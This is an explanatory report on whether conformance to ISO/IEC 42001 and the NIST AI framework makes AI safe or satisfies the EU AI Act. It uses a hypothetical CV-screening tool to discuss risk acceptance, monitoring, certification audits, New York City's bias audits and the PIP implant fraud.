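Suppose two providers have these figures, and a fresh test confirms them. The first sets a new limit, which requires that the tool make no more errors than recruiters do in either group and that the gap be unlikely to exceed 6 points. The tool passes. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook section on this function, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice. The provider weighs the remaining risks against the 348 hours of reading that the tool saves recruiters per 10,000 applications. The provider's chief executive then records why the limit changed, accepts the residual risk and releases the tool.

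The second provider refuses because it expects many employers to use the tool. If four recruiters at different employers each have a 25% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four reject her is about 0.4%. If all four employers use the same tool for similar jobs, it may make the same mistake each time, and that chance could approach 23%.

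Some evidence supports this worry. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications that went through one vendor's tool. People who applied for several jobs were rejected from all of them more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The study did not establish how many of those people were qualified, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

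The second provider removes the cut-off and sells the tool only for sorting applications that recruiters will read anyway. Both providers conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and can say they follow the NIST framework, because each assessed the risk, applied its own criteria and had a manager approve the result. The second provider has the better argument if the tool has hundreds of customers, but the first provider's decision seems fine if it has one small customer.

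Some findings should stop a release under either approach. One is a higher error rate for group B than recruiters have without the tool, since people in that group would be harmed for everyone else's convenience. Another is an employer's refusal to share the data needed for monitoring, because the provider would not know if the tool got worse.

### What the employer needs to know

Control A.8.2 requires the provider to give users the "necessary information", but the provider decides what is necessary. Annex B suggests including the system's accuracy, when to override it and any harms to particular groups. NIST's Manage 1.4 calls for documenting residual risks to buyers and end users, but does not clearly require the provider to share that documentation with them. A provider could conform to both without disclosing the 3-point gap. Withholding it would be foolish and unfair, because only the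 employer can act on the gap from day to day.

A useful notice might fit on one page. It would give the error rates in plain numbers: the tool rejects about 20 of every 100 qualified applicants in group A and about 23 of every 100 in group B. It would name the kinds of job for which the company has never tested the tool, and rule out using the scores to choose people for redundancy. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, so the notice should list the untested jobs near the top.

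The notice should also explain when to overrule a score, for example when the tool has missed a licence listed on the CV. The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for this kind of guidance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises that research, also recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

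The provider should not present its fairness measure as conclusive. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an employer's reviewer in the EU would not have to follow the provider's statistical measure and should consider non-discrimination law instead. EU courts have so far relied less on statistics than on context, so a small gap in error rates may do little to settle a discrimination claim there.

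### When a supplier's model changes without notice

The hiring tool uses another company's language model to read CVs. If the supplier updates that model, the tool's scores can change even if the software company has changed nothing. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the software company to review the consequences of such unintended changes. NIST's Manage 3.2 calls for regular monitoring of pre-trained models.

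The company can ask for notice in the contract and, if the supplier offers it, keep the tool on one dated version of the model. Neither is enough, because suppliers forget to send notices and eventually retire old versions.

The company also keeps 500 test CVs and scores them every night. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, so it first measures the normal variation and finds that between 2 and 4 of the CVs cross the cut-off from one night to the next. One Tuesday, 31 cross it. The company stops using the scores that morning and switches to a second model it has already tested, which is the kind of contingency plan Govern 6.2 calls for. Without the second model, it would have to use scores it didn't trust or go without scores. It then asks the supplier what changed.

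### Monitoring after release

After release, the company no longer has a panel to decide which applicants are qualified. Reading a random 1,000 applications would take 50 hours and measure the gap between the groups only to within about 9 points either way, so the company does this once a quarter and relies in between on indicators that take less time to check. It sets the trigger levels before release, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result.

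| Measure | How often | Investigate | Switch off the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio for each type of job (0.88 overall in testing) | Monthly | Below 0.80 | Below 0.60 |
| Qualified people rejected, according to a panel | Quarterly, and in any investigation | Above 26% in either group | Above 35% in either group |
| Test CVs that cross the cut-off | Nightly | 10 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
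| Successful appeals by applicants | Weekly | Twice the usual number | Decided case by case |

In September a large nursing college renames its diploma. The tool has never processed the new name, so it scores the diploma's holders too low, and most of them happen to be in group B. This is an example of drift, in which the applications change while the software stays the same.

In October, 1,200 people in group A and 800 in group B apply for nursing posts. The tool advances 372 (31%) from group A and 176 (22%) from group B, a ratio of 0.71, which triggers an investigation. The ratio across all 20,000 applications that month is still 0.86, so a company that checked only the total would miss the problem. Stanford HAI reports the same problem in real data. The vendor's results showed no adverse impact when the researchers pooled them, but when they analyzed each position separately, 26% of Black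 applicants had applied for jobs where the tool's recommendations had an adverse impact on their group.

A panel spends 31 hours reading the 624 rejected nursing applications from group B and finds 103 qualified people, or 43% of the qualified nurses in the group. The company therefore switches off the cut-off for nursing posts, using the mechanism that Manage 2.4 calls for. Annex B suggests planning for a return to an earlier version. That would fix a faulty update, but it wouldn't help here because the earlier version doesn't recognize the new diploma either.

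The company searches its logs for the diploma and finds 64 qualified people whom the tool rejected, 12 of them in group A. It tells the employers within two days. For 41 of the 64, the post is still open and a recruiter reads the application, but for the other 23 the post is no longer open. ISO/IEC 42001's control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users, here the employers, about incidents. Only NIST's Manage 4.3 also covers telling the applicants, so the company drafts a letter for employers to send them.

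Adding the diploma to the tool's list of qualifications corrects the fault, but the company also has to look for the cause. It finds that nobody was tracking changes in qualifications, so it adds a weekly count of qualifications that the tool doesn't recognise. This would be quicker and more reliable than checking the selection ratio every week instead of every month. With only 200 nurses from group B a week, chance alone could move their selection rate by 6 points, and most alarms from a weekly ratio check would be false. The company also checks teaching and electrical jobs for the same fault and retests the tool on nursing applications. The error rate in group B is now 24%, and the company turns the cut-off back on.

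If the rate had stayed above 35%, the company should have withdrawn the tool from nursing posts. Govern 1.7 calls for phasing out systems without increasing risk, so the company would have needed to warn hospitals first. A hospital that suddenly lost the tool with 500 applications to review might read the first 50 and ignore the rest.

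## Does conformance show that an AI system is safe?

Conformance does not show that an AI system is safe. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation's management system meets the standard, and a claim to follow the NIST framework is evidence of less. Neither is a test of the AI system itself. Organisations that conform might still cause less harm than those that don't, but nobody seems to have measured this for AI.

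### What a certificate covers

According to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, certification demonstrates that a management system meets the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives, and works in practice. BSI is the British standards body and also sells certification. Because the organisation sets its own policy and objectives, a company that chooses a loose limit can meet it with a poor tool.

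*CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a way to add security checks to ISO/IEC 42001 audits, notes that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system that controls physical equipment. Marketing tends to claim more. BSI (2026), for example, wrote that accredited certification helps organisations demonstrate that their AI systems are "developed, deployed, and managed ethically". An audit could support the claim that the systems are managed, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test of whether they are managed ethically.

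A buyer who wants assurance about the product needs product certification, which follows a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A product scheme can use a management system certificate to avoid duplicate tests, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, ISO's standard for AI certifiers (ISO, 2025).

### The two audit stages and the visits afterwards

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certification bodies. According to slides from the accreditation body IAS (*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9*, 2021), a company applying to a certification body states the scope it wants and discloses any consultant who worked on its management system.

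In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents. At the software company, they would look at the scope, AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, check that the company had planned its internal audit and management review, and decide whether it was ready for stage 2.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They might pick the group B risk from the register and ask for the test results, the chief executive's approval and the latest monitoring figures. They would probably not run 10,000 applications through the tool themselves. If the register and the test report both gave the gap between the groups as 3 points, they would have little reason to question how the panel decided who was qualified.

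A major nonconformity is one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The company must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

Under the general rules, certification runs in a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits in the first two years and a recertification audit in the third. A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system. Auditors also work from samples, so according to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an audit cannot guarantee full conformity.

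### Who checks the auditors?

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess whether a certifier is competent and impartial. A certifier can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the documents that apply to them. A checklist from India's accreditation body (NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026)) reproduces much of the text. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI and management systems. The team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part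 of the management system that failed. For the hiring tool, the certifier would need people who understand both language processing and recruitment.

Some certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, reports that Canada's accreditation body approved its first certifier against a draft of the standard and then moved it to the final text. Auditors who certified a company in early 2025 may have been excellent, but they were not working to the published standard.

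ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also bars them from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The general rules normally require people who have advised a client to wait two years before helping to audit it.

The client chooses and pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality. Evidence from other industries suggests that the threat is real. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid rather than the buyer, and when the auditors had audited the same factory before.

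An experiment in India shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those plants then polluted less.

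ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no central fund to pay auditors and does not assign them at random. Accreditation bodies observe some audits, which is a weaker form of rechecking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a programme to accredit auditors of the leading AI developers, and an oversight body with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. That would help guard against capture by industry, but the Indian result suggests that it also matters who picks the auditor.

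### How a narrow scope leaves out the risky product

The company proposes the scope, so it can obtain a genuine certificate that does not cover its riskiest product. Suppose the software company sells the hiring tool and a program that schedules interviews, and also uses a chatbot on its own helpdesk. Any of these scopes could appear on a certificate:

| Scope on the certificate | Does it cover the hiring tool? |
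|---|---|
| Development and support of AI products for recruitment | Yes |
| Development of the interview-scheduling assistant | No |
| Use of AI in the company's customer support | No, because it covers AI the company uses, not AI it sells |

With any of these scopes, the company could put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its home page. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that the scope on the certificate not be misleading or ambiguous, and it forbids companies from implying that the certificate covers a product's conformity. The second scope in the table is clear, but a busy employer may still never read it.

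A company might reasonably start with a low-risk product to learn the method and add the hiring tool a year later. It might also leave the tool out because it expects the tool's records to fail the audit, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies. The employer should ask for the certificate itself, check that the scope names the product, and then ask for the statement of applicability.

### Following NIST is a declaration

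ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* distinguishes three kinds of assessment. In a first-party assessment an organisation evaluates itself, in a second-party assessment a customer or partner evaluates it, and in a third-party assessment an independent body does. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is a third-party assessment, while a claim to follow the NIST framework is usually a first-party one because NIST offers no certificate.

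A provider can pay a consultant to review its practices against the NIST framework. The consultant may do this well, but the framework doesn't define what counts as passing, and NIST doesn't approve anyone to certify that a provider has passed. A large employer could instead carry out its own second-party review and ask to see evidence such as the fairness results under Measure 2.11. A small employer with one vacancy has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to do this.

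A detailed declaration is still useful. If a provider publishes what it has done under each of the 72 subcategories, with dates and test results, a customer can check some of it and notice what is missing.

### How many certificates are there?

There seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) covers 16 standards, including ISO 9001 on quality management (1,474,118 certificates) and ISO 14001 on environmental management (676,232), but not ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, which sells certification, reports from its own research that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but taking steps is much easier than passing an audit.

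Many well-known technology companies hold certificates. AI CERTs lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Darktrace. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and adds IBM Granite, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. The scope of a certificate matters because some of these entries are only part of a company: Granite is a family of AI models, and Google Cloud is one division of Google.

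### Is there evidence of fewer AI harms?

No published study appears to show that following ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework reduces harm from AI. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making AI applications accountable, reports little evidence on adoption of the ISO standard because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

The NIST framework has been available since January 2023, so its newness is a weaker explanation for the lack of evidence. Researchers also can't easily tell which companies follow it, which makes it harder to study.

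A good study would take perhaps 200 providers of hiring tools and measure how many qualified applicants each tool wrongly rejected. It would measure again three years later and compare the providers that had obtained a certificate with similar ones that had not. This would take a lot of work, since someone would have to judge the applications for every tool. Counting reported incidents would be easier but could mislead, because a certified company has a process for recording faults and might look worse than a rival that records none.

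### What older management standards achieved

The best available evidence comes from standards that work in a similar way but cover other risks. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is about quality, not safety, so there was perhaps little reason to expect a larger effect on injuries.

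Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and record of obeying the law.

The study closest to this question examines OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and after certification their injuries and illnesses fell by about 20%.

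That study found both a selection effect and an improvement. Suppose certified workplaces have 5 injuries per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 8. If the certified workplaces had 6 before they applied, and the others have not changed, certification can explain at most 1 injury of the 3-injury difference. This may not matter to a buyer who only wants a safe supplier, but it should matter to a legislator considering mandatory certification, because forcing the other workplaces to get certified would not make them resemble the ones that volunteered.

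Matching and statistical controls reduce the problem but cannot remove it. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for a certificate and fix the machines, and researchers would then attribute the improvement from the repairs to the certificate.

Averages also hide companies that get certified but change little. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the adoption was ceremonial, with documents that satisfied auditors but had little to do with daily work. Nine cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that a certifier can pass a system that staff mostly ignore.

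It is reasonable to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001 on this evidence, but there are two reasons to expect less than a 20% improvement. Workplace injuries are visible, and US law requires many employers to record them, but when a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the error usually goes unnoticed and unrecorded. The plants that Potoski and Prakash studied also had legal limits on their emissions, whereas a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 mostly sets its own limits.

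### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires something closer to a product test. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP, the city department responsible. The auditor calculates a selection ratio, which the city calls an "impact ratio", for each sex and racial group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

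Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its use of a tool meets one of these conditions. An employer using the hiring tool could decide that its recruiters' judgment counts for more than the tool's ranking and conclude that it needs no audit.

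Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or falls outside it. They conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The city's fines could reach at most about $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results might help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

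The audits that do exist have serious gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 that the researchers could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The earlier study found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because an audit with thirty ratios is included in the 53% even if only one ratio is low.

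In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, which can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 350 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.86, and the sex of another 500 applicants is unknown. If those 500 were all women and the tool selected none of them, the selection rate for women would fall to 20% (300 of 1,500) and the ratio to 0.57. Using worst-case calculations like this one, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

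Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so an employer might publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used made-up "test data", and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the test couldn't reveal anything about the tool. The city's rules did little to prevent such choices. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

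New York City rarely checked whether employers followed its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. The city department enforcing the law had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, only 3 reached the right place.

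None of this involved ISO/IEC 42001, and management system audits have rules on auditors' competence that New York's law lacks. But both kinds of audit share a weakness, which is that the organisation being audited has a lot of influence over what the auditor examines. Employers covered by New York's law at least had to publish figures about the tool, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no such figures.

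AI auditing in general is immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of how AI systems fit together and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, and about two-thirds were concepts or proposals.

### Counting the risks that a framework misses

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) reported in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed". Five researchers read NIST's guidance, a British data protection toolkit and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI line by line, looking for passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They listed 78 concerns about the NIST text. Four industry experts checked some of the study's results. The study did not cover ISO/IEC 42001.

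To get the 69% figure for NIST, the researchers counted the concerns they had themselves rated as high or extremely high risk, which they called "unaddressed", and divided by the total number of concerns they had found. The figure is therefore not the share of AI risks that NIST misses. By this measure, a framework with one serious flaw and no minor ones would score 100% and look worse than one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones, which would score 50%.

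The paper's arithmetic is also wrong. It lists 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns for NIST, which makes 49 of 78, or 63%. The percentages for the other two documents don't match their counts either. These figures come from the first version, which Madhavan and colleagues revised in July 2025.

The individual concerns are more useful than the percentage. The researchers object, for example, that NIST's guidance does not define "acceptable limits" and calls for "regular tracking" without specifying how often. Two companies could read those words very differently, and one that tracked its system only once a year would be an easier target for attackers. The researchers agreed closely on which passages were vague (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they did not test whether companies that followed the guidance suffered more attacks.

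### The PIP breast implants

A company can have a certified quality system and still sell a dangerous product for years. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants used in dozens of countries. European law required an outside body to approve its quality system, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland did so. For much of the 2000s, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design.

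TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. About 300,000 women had received the implants by then. A British expert group found them at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but its tests of the gel showed no significant risk to health.

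The auditors may have assessed the documented system correctly, but the company was making a different product. Its purchase ledger would have shown far too little medical gel for the number of implants, and a laboratory could have identified the industrial gel in any implant.

A provider of AI could do the same with much less effort. The software company might show its auditors test results for the retrained hiring tool while still selling the old version because it ran faster. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the version in the test report with the one customers were using, or send the live tool some test CVs. ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logs that could help, but the company decides what they contain.

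EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows unannounced visits in some cases, such as to investigate a complaint, but doesn't require routine surveillance audits to be unannounced.

### Can audits catch neglect?

Defenders of certification can accept all this but reply that PIP committed fraud, whereas most harm from AI probably comes from carelessness. Even an auditor with no way to find the 15-point gap between groups A and B could easily have found that nobody had checked for one. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds that because audits and certificates are public, companies have a reason to improve before they fail an audit.

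Sampling supports the first part of this reply. Suppose the software company released 60 updates last year, and the auditor picks 6 at random and asks for the risk assessment of each. If the company skipped the assessment for 30 of the 60, the auditor has about a 1% chance of missing all of them. If it skipped only 3, the chance is about 72%. An audit is therefore very likely to catch a company that routinely skips assessments, but it will often miss an occasional lapse, even though that lapse may involve the update that harms people.

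Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and a company that has never assessed its AI is unlikely to invite an auditor, so audits mostly reach companies that were already making some effort. Customers can change this. If large employers refuse to buy a hiring tool without a certificate that covers it, careless providers have to do the work needed for certification or lose the sale. Those employers should still ask for the tool's error rates, because a provider can pass the audit even if its tool makes many errors.

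## Does conformance satisfy the EU AI Act?

A provider can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still break the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a standard gives a provider a legal advantage only after the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one standard for high-risk systems, and it is not ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework has no status under the Act.

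### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not explain how to test this. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details. Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to a cited harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

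In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how a standard reaches that point:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it. For the Act, it asked CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC in 2023, and amended the request in 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but they have no vote.
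3. Anyone can comment on the draft during a "public enquiry". CEN and CENELEC then adopt and publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. Its checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. The presumption starts only then.

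The European Parliament or a member state can still object after that, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption protects against

Suppose a cited standard required providers to test hiring tools on at least 1,000 fresh applications, and the software company did so. An inspector who thought 1,000 was too few would have to show that the tool fell short of the Act. Without the standard, the company would have to justify the number. The company doesn't need a certificate to benefit, because the presumption depends on conforming to the standard, regardless of who checked.

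A standard on data quality gives no presumption of conformity with the Act's human oversight requirements, and a company that skipped the required test can't claim any presumption. Under Article 82, an authority can order a provider to act on a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim, and EU product liability law applies separately.

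It is also unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management, which is in Article 17. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, which predates the 2026 amendments, describes Article 40 as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission also asked for a standard on Article 17, and the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), refers to a presumption covering the Act's "requirements or obligations". Authorities will probably accept the standard as evidence for Article 17 either way.

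### Articles 9 and 17 beside ISO/IEC 42001

Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act and includes written policies and procedures on at least 13 subjects.

| Subject | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules apply to | Each high-risk system, throughout its life (Article 9) | The organisation's management system, within a scope it chooses |
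| Which risks count | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 9) | Risks to the organisation's AI objectives, plus a separate assessment of effects on people |
| Foreseeable misuse | The provider must evaluate it (Article 9) | The impact assessment must cover it |
| Choice of measures | Design changes first, then other controls, then information and training (Article 9) | The organisation chooses |
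| Residual risk | Must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole (Article 9) | Managers approve it under the organisation's own criteria |
| Testing | Before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | The organisation defines its own tests and criteria |
| Purpose of the management system | Compliance with the Act (Article 17) | Responsible AI and the organisation's own objectives, including a commitment to meet applicable requirements |
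| Serious incidents | Procedures for reporting them to the authorities (Article 17) | A plan for telling users, and any outside reporting the organisation is obliged to do |

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for Article 17 but "ruled the international standard to be unsuitable". It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk and in the purpose of their management systems. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had made a similar point in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). It wanted standards that deal with the risks AI products pose to individuals, whereas the international standards mostly dealt with organisations and their objectives.

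A company that took its ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment and its commitment to obey the law seriously would arguably look for most of the risks in Article 9. But the standard lets the company weigh the results against its commercial aims, while under the Act a risk to applicants' fundamental rights counts even if it threatens none of the company's objectives.

The second gap is that one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover several AI systems, and the auditor might look closely at only one. Suppose the company sells the hiring tool and another high-risk system that allocates shifts to workers according to their past behaviour. Under the Act, each system needs its own risk management, tests and technical file.

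The third gap, on residual risk, would probably change the hiring tool most. Under its monitoring plan, the company investigates only if the tool wrongly rejects more than 26% of qualified applicants in either group. If the rate is 23% and another round of retraining could reduce it to 15%, the company could leave the tool unchanged and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", so meeting the company's own limit would not be enough.

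The Act doesn't define "acceptable" either. The provider makes the first judgement, as it does under the ISO standard, but under the Act a public authority can disagree. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In one way the Act requires less than the ISO standard, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an employer closes its personnel department because the tool is so quick, Article 9 doesn't require the provider to deal with the lost jobs.

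### What the European edition changes

CEN approved the European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, in March 2026. National standards bodies in 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as Britain and Türkiye, had to adopt it by September and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Ireland, for example, now sells it as I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The European edition requires nothing new of an organisation that already conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

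The "EN" on the cover of the European edition does not make it a harmonised standard. European standards written to support a law normally include an Annex ZA, which matches their clauses to the legal requirements. The contents page that ISO/IEC and CEN published for the European edition lists only the original Annexes A to D. The Commission does not appear to have cited the standard for the Act, and it has little reason to after its finding on Article 17. The Irish shop warns buyers on its ISO/IEC 42001 page to check for a citation, because only cited standards give the presumption of conformity.

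### The standards written for the Act

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and the Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft JTC 21 had produced for the Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. A year later the Commission was still "concerned by the delay". It could have written "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity under Article 41, but it said it had no plans to and might issue guidance instead.

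The first standard to be ready was EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the engineering news site Ingenieros.es, reports that it is the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

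EN 18286 is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set of standards for high-risk AI. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it includes measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. BSI says that EN 18286 aligns with ISO/IEC 42001 and can help a provider prepare for a conformity assessment. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore extend its existing management system, but it would first need to compare the two standards clause by clause.

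The risk management standard, prEN 18228, matters more for the hiring tool because Article 9 is about the system's own risks. The Commission does not appear to have cited this standard by early December. A provider can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its procedures but must make its own case that the residual risk is acceptable. This is awkward for providers because a testing procedure is usually easier to write than a test that an authority will accept.

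### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in May 2026 to postpone both dates. The adopted law gives these:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
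| Safety components and other AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first old deadline. The reasons given in the preamble include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general wording required.

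The new dates are fixed, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standard on risk management isn't ready. The delay makes applicants wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Some may wait longer, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly.

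### How far has the hiring company got?

Assume that the software company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the hiring tool, and that it did the testing and monitoring described earlier.

| Duty under the Act | What the company has | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A risk register, test results and a recorded decision to release | Show that further design changes are not feasible, judge the overall risk, and consider applicants under 18 and other vulnerable groups |
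| Data (Article 10) | Records of the training data and of the CVs it added | Examine all the data for possible bias and gaps, and justify any use of sensitive data |
| Technical file and logs (Articles 11, 12, 18 and 19) | Test reports and event logs | Assemble the file in the form the Act requires and keep it for 10 years; keep logs for at least six months |
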